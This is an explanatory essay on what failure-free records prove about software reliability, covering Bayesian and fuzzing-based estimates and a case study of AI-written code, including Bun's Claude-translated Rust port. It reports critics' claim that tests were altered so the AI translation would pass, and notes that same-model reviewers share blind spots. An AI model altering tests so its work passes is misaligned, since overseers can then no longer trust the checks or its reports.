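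Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on prior beliefs. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers running a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years. Repairing bugs during testing does not help enough. When Butler and Finelli extrapolated a reliability growth model for one experimental program to the required level, they estimated that finding the last bug alone would take 340,000 years.

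Slow systems are an exception, because testers can supply inputs faster than they arrive in use. If a program receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers cannot shorten the wait in this way.

Another proposed solution is to have three teams write the same program and use the majority result. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in ten billion hours. But programmers can make similar mistakes. If joint failures instead occur once in ten million hours, a 100-year test still has a 92 per cent chance of showing none. The testers could then believe the system was over 300 times more reliable than it is. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that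 versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Littlewood and Strigini write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that they had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers now allow far more simulated testing, so the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment would detect a wrong answer.

### Six months or a year without a report

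If hidden flaws have exponentially distributed lifetimes with a mean of 1,501 days, the average that Alexopoulos and colleagues found, the share discovered within *t* days is 1 − e^(−*t*/1,501). That is 11 per cent in six months and 22 per cent in a year.

Now suppose that a new program has either no flaws or five, with even odds. If it has five and people find each one independently, the chance that none comes to light in six months is

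e^(−5 × 182.5/1,501) = 0.54

If it has none, silence is certain. Bayes' rule therefore gives the probability of no flaws after six silent months as

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.54) = 0.65

After a silent year, the chance of missing all five is 0.30 and the probability of no flaws is 77 per cent. Different numbers of flaws and different mean lifetimes change the result considerably:

| Number of flaws, if there are any | Mean lifetime (days) | Probability of none after six months | After a year |
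|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,501 | 53% | 56% |
| 5 | 1,501 | 65% | 77% |
| 20 | 1,501 | 92% | 99% |
| 5 | 758, as in Chromium | 77% | 92% |
| 5 | 3,169, as in tcpdump | 57% | 64% |

A silent year is strong evidence against 20 flaws and weak evidence against one, but an attacker may need only one.

Starting with even odds that a large program has no flaws is generous. Someone who started with a 10 per cent chance would reach only 27 per cent after a year without reported problems. Assuming that the program has either no flaws or five is also generous. If the number of flaws instead follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of five, the chance of none rises from 0.7 to 2.0 per cent over that year, and the expected number falls only from 5 to 3.9.

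The mean of 1,501 days comes from well-known projects that many people examine. If a private program gets a tenth of that attention and its flaws last ten times as long, a year without reported problems raises the chance that it has no flaws from 50 to only 53 per cent. The mean also covers only flaws that somebody eventually found. If the five flaws are of a kind that no current method can find, there will be no reports whether or not they exist, so the chance stays at 50 per cent however long the period lasts.

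The calculation also assumes that each flaw has a constant chance of discovery. If some flaws are easy to find and others are hard, the first months without reports mostly rule out the easy ones, and later months add less evidence than the table suggests. Discoveries also may not be independent. If all five flaws are in a file that nobody has opened, one careful reader might find them all at once, so a period without reports would be no better evidence against five flaws than against one.

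### Starting from the least favourable belief

Since the starting belief matters so much, an assessor should be able to defend it, but few can justify an exact probability for every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the probabilities for which they have good evidence. They then consider every complete starting belief that agrees with those probabilities and use the one that gives the worst result.

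Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe a simple case from earlier work by Strigini and Povyakalo. The assessor gives a probability *q* that the program has no faults at all, and assumes nothing about how often it fails if it does have some. If a faulty program fails on each demand with probability *x*, then after *k* demands without failure, the chance of handling another *m* is

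[*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *x*)^(*k*+*m*)] / [*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *x*)^*k*]

The chance of repeating a clean record is lowest when the failure rate *x* is moderate, because a program with a high rate would probably have failed already and one with a very low rate is unlikely to fail soon. If *q*, the probability that the program is perfect, is 50 per cent, the chance of repeating a clean record of any length is at least 83 per cent. It is at least 48 per cent if *q* is 10 per cent, and at least 18 per cent if *q* is 1 per cent. The chance can therefore be lower than the even odds that Littlewood and Strigini calculated, but a justified belief that the program may be perfect can raise it well above even.

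A cautious assessor may need many more failure-free demands if prior beliefs about the failure rate are specified only roughly. Salako and Muhammad consider an assessor who wants a 99 per cent chance that a program will handle its next 46 demands. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. The assessor needs 46,861 if they keep only that belief's probabilities that the failure rate is below one in a million, between that and one in 10,000, or higher. By their formula, the worst belief consistent with this outline puts nearly all the weight on a failure rate of about one in 4,200.

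Evidence that a program may be perfect has to come from its design, from proofs or from the record of similar programs. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known, the chance that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, that chance is still only about 92 per cent. In 2011 they complained that nobody records how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

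### What makes silence informative

A defect is reported only if somebody triggers it, notices the failure and tells the developers. Suppose a defect causes 30 failures in a year, users notice one in ten, and they report one in ten of those. The expected number of reports is 0.3, so the chance of a year without reports is 74 per cent. If people report only a fraction *r* of failures, the upper limit given by the rule of three rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*nr*), which is ten times higher when they report one failure in ten.

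Automatic monitoring can raise *r* by detecting crashes and wrong results that users would ignore. An organisation that has no way to receive reports, or never reads them, learns almost nothing from their absence.

The amount of use can also be misleading. A program that processes the same file every night runs 365 times a year, but those runs test little more than a single run would. Variety matters because failures often come in clusters, as when a program fails on every record from one supplier. Suppose a program fails on 1 in 1,000 demands overall, in clusters that average 100 failures in a row. It has about a 97 per cent chance of handling 3,000 consecutive demands without failing. If the failures were independent, the chance would be 5 per cent.

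Salako warns in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) that ignoring even slight correlation between test results can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic reliability claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that, under some cautious starting beliefs, a very long run of successes eventually lowers confidence that the program is reliable enough, because the assessor can interpret the run as a sign of strong correlation in a program that narrowly misses the reliability target.

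A period without reported problems is stronger evidence when people were deliberately searching for defects than when they were only using the software, because a search can cover inputs that users rarely supply, as it did in bash after Shellshock. A useful record of the period would therefore include who searched, for how long and with what tools, but most programs have no such record.

### Inputs that an attacker chooses

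Reliability figures apply to a particular operational profile, which is the mix of inputs the software receives in use. The failure rate is the share of that mix that causes failures. A record without failures can show that this share is small, but not that it is zero.

Only a name of exactly 32 characters triggers the defect in the function `store_name`. Suppose one new user in ten million has such a name. After a million registrations, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody has triggered the defect. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of three failures per million registrations. This limit holds for ordinary users but not for an attacker, who can choose the name.

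More use in the same environment does not show how well a program will withstand attack. Littlewood and Strigini warn that nobody knows how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, and an attack changes the environment drastically. The absence of public reports is also weak evidence that nobody has found a flaw, because some people who find flaws stockpile them in secret.

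### When a fuzzer finds nothing new

Fuzzing can supply some of the unusual inputs that users do not, and developers can count those inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts a method from ecology to estimate what a fuzzer has not yet found. If a biologist has caught many insect species only once, there are probably many more still to be caught. In fuzzing, a "species" can be a piece of code that an input reaches or an error that it causes.

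The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input will reveal something new is

*f*₁/*n*

where *n* is the number of inputs so far and *f*₁ is the number of species seen exactly once. Suppose a fuzzer has tried a million inputs without finding a bug, and 20 pieces of code have run only once. The estimate is 20 in a million, or 1 in 50,000. Since a new bug is only one kind of new discovery, the chance that the next input reveals a bug should be no higher than this. Böhme calls the chance of finding a bug the residual risk.

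A small risk per input can still add up quickly. If a fuzzer runs 1,000 inputs a second and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of revealing something new, it will make a discovery every 50 seconds on average. Böhme gives the example of a client who demands a limit of 1 in 100 million. Even at that limit, the same fuzzer could make a discovery about every 28 hours.

Böhme tested the approach on six programs, over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, and found the estimates reasonably accurate. Later work identified errors in both directions. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) points out that coverage-guided fuzzers learn as they run, so their chance of finding a particular error rises over time. An estimate that ignores this can be too low.

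Lee and Böhme (2025) show in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* that the estimate can also be far too high. In their example, the hundredth input is the first to follow a long path through the program, and the number of pieces of code reached only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The Good–Turing formula then gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one such piece, which gives 3 out of 100, or 0.03. On eight real programs, their method's typical error was a fifth of the Good–Turing formula's.

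Some fuzzers compare pairs of runs for differences, such as a delay that reveals something about a password. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (Baez and Diamond, 2025) uses the statistics of rare extremes to estimate the risk that further runs will produce a larger difference than any seen so far.

All such estimates depend on the search method. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) interprets residual risk as the chance that an attacker finds a vulnerability the assessor missed, assuming the attacker has neither a better fuzzer nor more resources. This assumption matters for bugs like the web server's division by zero. A very low estimate would be correct for a fuzzer that picks numbers at random, but an attacker who reads the code can trigger the bug with a single input.

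The estimates also apply only to the version the fuzzer tested. *Raise or Check?* proposes assessing the risk of each day's changes and adding fuzzing on the riskiest days. In a simulation based on 15 C and C++ projects, the most efficient rule used about 92 fuzzing sessions for each vulnerability found.

### Evidence of ordinary reliability

Long, well-monitored use is nevertheless evidence that software works reliably for its ordinary users. If 10,000 machines run the same version for a year without failure, they accumulate about 88 million hours of use. By the rule of three, one machine should fail no more than once in about 3,300 years. If monitoring catches only one failure in ten, the limit is still about once in 330 years. That is reliable enough for most purposes, provided that the machines do varied work and future use resembles past use.

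Failure-free testing can also demonstrate that software meets some safety requirements. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that did not allow anyone to assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. About 30,000 representative tests without a failure would support that figure at 95 per cent confidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

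Large-scale use can eventually show more about reliability than any test before release. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which ran complex software and reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. That record was evidence of high reliability, but it did not rule out a large outage, and one occurred in January 1990.

Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that when a failure is repaired during testing, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing than to start the test again. In their example, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, one failure raises the total number of demands needed from 4,602 to 9,229. Even that assumption may not be cautious enough, because a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes.

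## Trusting AI-generated code that has shown no problems

Companies now depend on a great deal of AI-written code, and much of it has caused no reported problems. Most of it is also very new. If its vulnerabilities take as long to find as those in older software, few of them would have been found yet.

### How old the code is

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they are added to the main code. The company labels the pull requests it attributes to AI. Few had the label in June 2025, when the company's technical chief told engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026 about 90 per cent had it, and the share had risen fastest after November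 2025. Most of the labelled code was therefore probably less than six months old when the study ended.

Other projects have adopted AI tools more slowly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. It reports no traces of AI tools in early 2024 and traces in 17 per cent of pull requests by the end of the study.

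AI companies say they have gone further. Anthropic owns Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs. By August 2026, Bun's founder, Jarred Sumner, was claiming that most of its pull requests came from "Claude prompting Claude", whereas six months earlier most had come from people prompting Claude. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* quotes the claim, which included no count.

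To see what such ages imply, suppose that developers have used AI to write code at a steady rate for a period *T*, and that its flaws have exponentially distributed lifetimes with mean *m*. The oldest code has been in use for the whole period and the newest for no time at all. Averaged over all of it, the share of flaws found so far is

1 − (*m*/*T*)(1 − e^(−*T*/*m*))

| AI has written code for | Mean of 758 days, as in Chromium | Mean of 1,501 days, as in all 11 projects | Mean of 3,169 days, as in tcpdump |
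|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| One year | 21% | 11% | 6% |
| Two years | 36% | 21% | 11% |

If vulnerabilities last the average lifetime, about four fifths of those that people will eventually find would still be undiscovered after two years. The share already found is probably even lower than the formula gives, because the use of AI has grown quickly, so most of the code is newer than the formula assumes. Ordinary bugs surface sooner. Half of those in Qu's kernel data were fixed within about eight months, so a year without problems is better evidence that code is free of ordinary bugs than that it is free of vulnerabilities.

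### Recognising AI-written code

He et al. had unusually good records, including the company's label on some pull requests and logs from its two AI coding tools showing who used them, when and how heavily. They do not know how the company chooses which pull requests to label, and they warn that the labelled ones may be safer changes than average.

Outsiders have to look for traces the tools leave, such as a line in the commit message that names the tool as co-author. A developer can delete that line, and someone who copies code from a chat window may leave no trace. The lack of matches in early 2024 suggests that the methods in *Comprehension Audits* rarely misclassify human work as AI work. It doesn't show how much AI work they miss, so the 17 per cent is best treated as a minimum.

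Any comparison of "AI" and "human" code will make the two look more alike than they are if the "human" group contains a lot of unlabelled AI code.

### Vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* describes the lab's attempt to count the CVEs and other published vulnerabilities that AI tools introduced. The system uses `git blame` to trace each fix to the commit that introduced the flaw, then checks that commit for signs of an AI tool. A language model then analyzes the vulnerability to assess whether the AI-written change caused it.

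By 24 March 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* had listed 78 such vulnerabilities, 43 of them high or critical, after scanning 46,831 security advisories published since May 2025. The system could trace only the 24 per cent of advisories that had a known fix, about 11,200. The 78 are 0.7 per cent of those but only 0.17 per cent of all the advisories scanned, so the lower figure may understate the harm AI tools cause.

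The method also has the usual problem with `git blame`, which has nothing to trace when a fix only adds lines. The tracker could therefore easily miss vulnerabilities caused by an AI tool leaving out a check, and missing checks are a common cause of vulnerabilities.

Missing traces of AI use may matter even more. Hanqing Zhao, a researcher at the laboratory, called an earlier count of 74 a lower bound in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. His example was OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with more than 300 security advisories. AI tools appear to have written much of it, but most of the traces had been removed, and the laboratory could confirm only about 20 cases. If AI tools introduced even a third of OpenClaw's flaws, that project alone would have more AI-introduced flaws than the tracker lists in total.

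Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, and says that AI tools are "flooding" software with vulnerabilities. The count would have risen even if the tools had been adding flaws at a constant rate. If they began adding 100 flaws a month, with a mean lifetime of 1,501 days, people would be finding about 6 a month after three months and 22 a month after a year, because more undiscovered flaws would have accumulated. Growing use of AI tools and more searching would raise the count further.

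The tracker also cannot yet show how long such flaws last. Every flaw it lists had to be written, found and published within the short time these tools have been in wide use, so every lifetime it records is short.

### What a flat revert rate measures

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as AI took over writing the code. In the 7 and 14 days after merging AI-labelled work, developers there were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. The differences of 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points could easily be chance.

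He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That is fair, because a tool that kept breaking the product would have led to many reverts. But these measures detect only faults that people notice quickly. If vulnerabilities last a mean of 1,501 days, people find 0.9 per cent of them within two weeks. Suppose that 1,000 human-written pull requests contain ten vulnerabilities and 1,000 AI-written ones contain 20. Within two weeks, people would find an average of 0.09 vulnerabilities in the first group and 0.19 in the second, so they would most likely find none in either.

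The revert share also falls when output grows quickly, because each month's reverts mostly undo work from earlier months, when output was lower. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while pull requests of all kinds rose to 1.8 times theirs.

Bug fixes per developer rose by 2.6, which deserves at least as much attention as the reverts. The developers may have been using AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. He et al. could not tell which, because they had no data from the company's bug tracker. They also sorted pull requests largely by title, and AI tools write more uniform titles than people do, which could explain some of the increase.

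Earlier research that He and colleagues cite is mixed. One study found that developers revise agent-written code more often. In a controlled experiment, developers who extended code written with AI help had no more trouble maintaining it. A flaw that nobody has noticed doesn't affect how often code is revised or how easy it is to maintain.

### Reasons to expect longer lifetimes

AI tools have increased the amount of code much faster than the number of people checking it. In the same company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Combined with the growth in pull requests, this means roughly nine times as many went in without human review. Reviews with a written comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent of pull requests, while approvals without comment stayed at about half. Automated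 reviews rose from 19 to 84 per cent.

Studies of other projects disagree about whether AI-written changes get less scrutiny than human ones. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that 79 per cent of merged pull requests by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that the typical project reviews almost every change before merging it, whether a person or an agent wrote it, and that the unreviewed share of agents' work has been falling. It calculates a rate for each project before combining the rates, so a few huge projects cannot dominate the result. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), four of five agents received more comments per pull request than people did, although their work was merged sooner.

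*Comprehension Audits* may explain part of the disagreement. The review rate for AI-written pull requests was about 8 percentage points lower than for others, but the gap disappeared once the analysis gave weight to individual contributors instead of counting every pull request equally, so a few very productive people whose work received little review could have caused it. For "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent to below 30, or to 40 when the analysis covered only a fixed group of active repositories. Comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request, including those without traces of AI. Reviewers may be paying less attention to all code because there is so much more of it.

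Tests are a particular worry. Among projects in *3100 Opinions* that sometimes skip review, 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests went in unreviewed, compared with 25 per cent of their bug fixes. The study suggests that developers save their attention for riskier changes. A bad test cannot break a program by itself, but it can hide a mistake in the code it covers. For example, if a discount should start at 50 euros, a model may write code that applies it only above 50 and repeat the mistake in the test, which then passes.

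Much of the new code is also private. The company's code grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines in two years, and the outsiders who look for bugs in curl or Linux cannot see it. AI raised output by 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022 and by 12 per cent in older ones, though the smaller rise was not statistically significant. The new code therefore tends to be in software that has not been in use for long, where fewer old mistakes have had time to surface.

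### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun's developers moved the program from the Zig programming language to Rust in May 2026. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how Claude translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. He puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so he has an interest in the project's success, but he also describes its mistakes in detail.

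He first agreed on a translation guide with Claude and tried it on three files. Then up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, and two others looked for mistakes. These reviewers saw only the changed code, not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Further rounds fixed compilation errors and then test failures.

The review caught real problems. In one, the new code freed memory that another library, written in C, still needed. The Rust compiler had accepted the new code because it could not check how the C code would use that memory.

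Bun's tests were a strong check on the new version because people had written them for the old one, in a third language that worked with both. Sumner gives figures for three systems, and the suite makes more than a million comparisons on each. The new version passed the suite on all six supported platforms, and Sumner merged it on 14 May.

Sumner says he skipped or deleted no tests. Critics cited in Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* say some tests were changed so that the Rust version would pass. These claims may both be true. One old test expected an error when the program read a file with 25,000 nested levels. The Rust version used less memory per level and could read the file, so the test had to change even though the program had improved. Each such change still needs checking, because the new expected result doesn't come from the old program.

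### Nineteen mistakes that passed every test

By 8 July Sumner knew of 19 bugs that the translation had introduced, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks almost the same in the two languages but behaves differently. Here is one in simplified form:

```
assert(insert(file) == expected)          // Zig
debug_assert!(insert(file) == expected)   // Rust
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check the result. Zig always adds the file, but Rust leaves the line out of the version built for users, so the file never gets added there. Developers who tried the debug version saw nothing wrong, while users found that pages sometimes failed to update.

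Two copies of Claude, the same model that wrote the translation, had reviewed every line, so both presumably missed this defect. The reviewers had separate instructions and couldn't see the translator's reasoning, but they still shared its habits. Using a model from another company might help, though it has probably learned from much of the same public code.

People also contributed to the mistake. Piirainen quotes Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, who complains of "abuse of assertions" in Bun's original code. An assertion should only check something, but this one also did necessary work. That was harmless in Zig but became a bug when Claude copied it faithfully into Rust.

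Another case combined an old defect with a new one. Claude had left a temporary value in the code that stores long file names, which cut the number it could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272. Large projects reached the new limit and triggered an off-by-one error that had been in the Zig version all along. It had gone unnoticed because nobody had come close to 8.4 million names. Rust stopped the program, whereas the old macOS and Linux versions would have written past the end of the list.

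Bun's translation from Zig to Rust will complicate future studies of its defects. `git blame` on the Rust file leads to the translation in May 2026, even for a mistake that someone made in Zig years earlier. Defect lifetimes calculated from that date will be too short, and Claude will appear to have introduced errors that it only copied.

### What has surfaced since

Anthropic began shipping the Rust version of Bun inside its coding tool, Claude Code, on 17 June. Three weeks later, Sumner wrote that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found the version number of a Bun release that was not yet officially out in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that people were already using it. That so few users noticed is good evidence that Bun runs Claude Code properly. But every copy of Claude Code uses Bun in much the same way, so more users do little to test the parts of Bun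 that Claude Code doesn't use.

The first stable release followed on 20 August. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 2,900 fixes since version 1.3.0, but many of those problems were older than the translation. The notes for version 1.4.1 mention a bug introduced in 1.4.0 that made some programs exit before they had opened a network connection. Version 1.4.3, released on 10 October, fixed another 166 issues, according to *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026). These totals mix old bugs, translation mistakes and faults in new features, so they don't show how many defects came from the translation.

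The security record is also unclear. *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), a summary of changes in the week of the merge, mentions 36 security problems that an attacker could have reached, but does not give the number that came from the Zig code. The translation was 149 days old on 10 October. If its vulnerabilities have the same average lifetime as those in the 11 open-source projects, people would have found about 9 per cent of them by then.

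Later changes may be harder to supervise than the translation was. Piirainen counted 15,800 commits by Bun's automated account in one month, against 790 by Sumner, and more than 5,000 open pull requests. The translation could also be compared with a complete working program, but a new feature usually has no such reference.

### Reasons to expect shorter lifetimes

Bun also provides some of the best evidence that AI could shorten the time flaws stay hidden. Many bugs in the Zig version came from releasing memory too early, twice or never. In ordinary Rust, the compiler rejects the first two kinds before the program can run, and the language releases most memory automatically. The compiler's checks are a narrow form of proof. Unlike the proof of TimSort, which needed thousands of steps from people, they are repeated without extra human work every time somebody changes the code.

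The guarantee doesn't cover code that developers mark as "unsafe", which Bun needs to work with its C and C++ libraries. Piirainen thinks there is so much of it that the port has failed to deliver the promised safety. By Sumner's count, unsafe blocks contain about 27,000 of 780,000 lines, and most blocks are a single line. A mistake in an unsafe block can still damage memory used elsewhere, so the other 96 per cent is not completely protected. But reviewers now know which lines to examine first, and the Zig version had no such marks.

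A rewrite can also remove defects that developers had tolerated. Each time the old Bun bundled a project, it failed to release about 3 megabytes of memory. After 2,000 builds it was using 6.7 gigabytes, compared with 0.6 in the new version. The team had written a fix in Zig but had not felt confident enough to merge it. By July, Sumner had counted 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the new version fixed. Comparing this count with the 19 new bugs overstates the port's advantage, because users had been reporting problems in the old code for years and in the new code for only weeks. The counts also don't account for severity.

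Developers can now search new code before attackers have had much time to study it. After the merge, Bun's team completed 11 rounds of AI security review and began continuous fuzzing of the code that reads files and other structured text. By July the fuzzer had run that code 100 billion times, which led to about 15 pull requests with fixes. Older projects often went decades without this kind of testing. If these tools find flaws in Bun as easily as they found old flaws in curl, many should last for weeks instead of years, though this does not help with flaws the tools cannot find.

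### Checks that do more than wait

Another month without problems mostly adds evidence about the kinds of input users have already supplied. A useful check uses different kinds of input, or takes its expected results from a source other than the model that wrote the code.

Bun's new type checker, which looks for mismatched data in programs, shows how to do both. It is a translation of an existing checker for TypeScript, and it passes all 51,210 comparisons in TypeScript's own test suite. Sumner writes that such tests "aren't enough" for something so complex. His team therefore took 72 popular projects, broke their configuration, and ran both checkers on them. Every error had to match in file, line, column and error code. Broken projects make good tests because they run error-handling code, which ordinary use and official tests often miss.

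| Check | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that people wrote before the AI wrote the code | Expected answers that do not depend on the model | Inputs that nobody thought to test |
| Comparison with an older program | An expected answer for any input | Mistakes that both programs make |
| A memory-safe language | Protection on every path through ordinary code | Unsafe blocks, and code that safely does the wrong thing |
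| Fuzzing with new drivers | Billions of unusual inputs | Code without a driver, and wrong answers that cause no crash |
| Review by another model | Attention to rare cases that random inputs miss | Assumptions that the reviewer and the writer share |
| Review by a person who knows the product | Knowledge of what the code is supposed to do | Most of the code, if there is too much to read |

Two separate searches can also give a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, including ten of the first reviewer's. The second reviewer found half of the first's 20, so the 15 are perhaps half of all the flaws, for a total of 30. Together they found 25, leaving about five.

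The estimate works only if a flaw that one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other to find. Two copies of the same model would probably overlap more, say on 14 of the 15. The calculation would then give a total of 21, all already found, even if there were many more flaws that neither copy could detect. A company using this method should choose reviewers who are likely to miss different things, such as a model and a person, or a fuzzer and someone reading the code.
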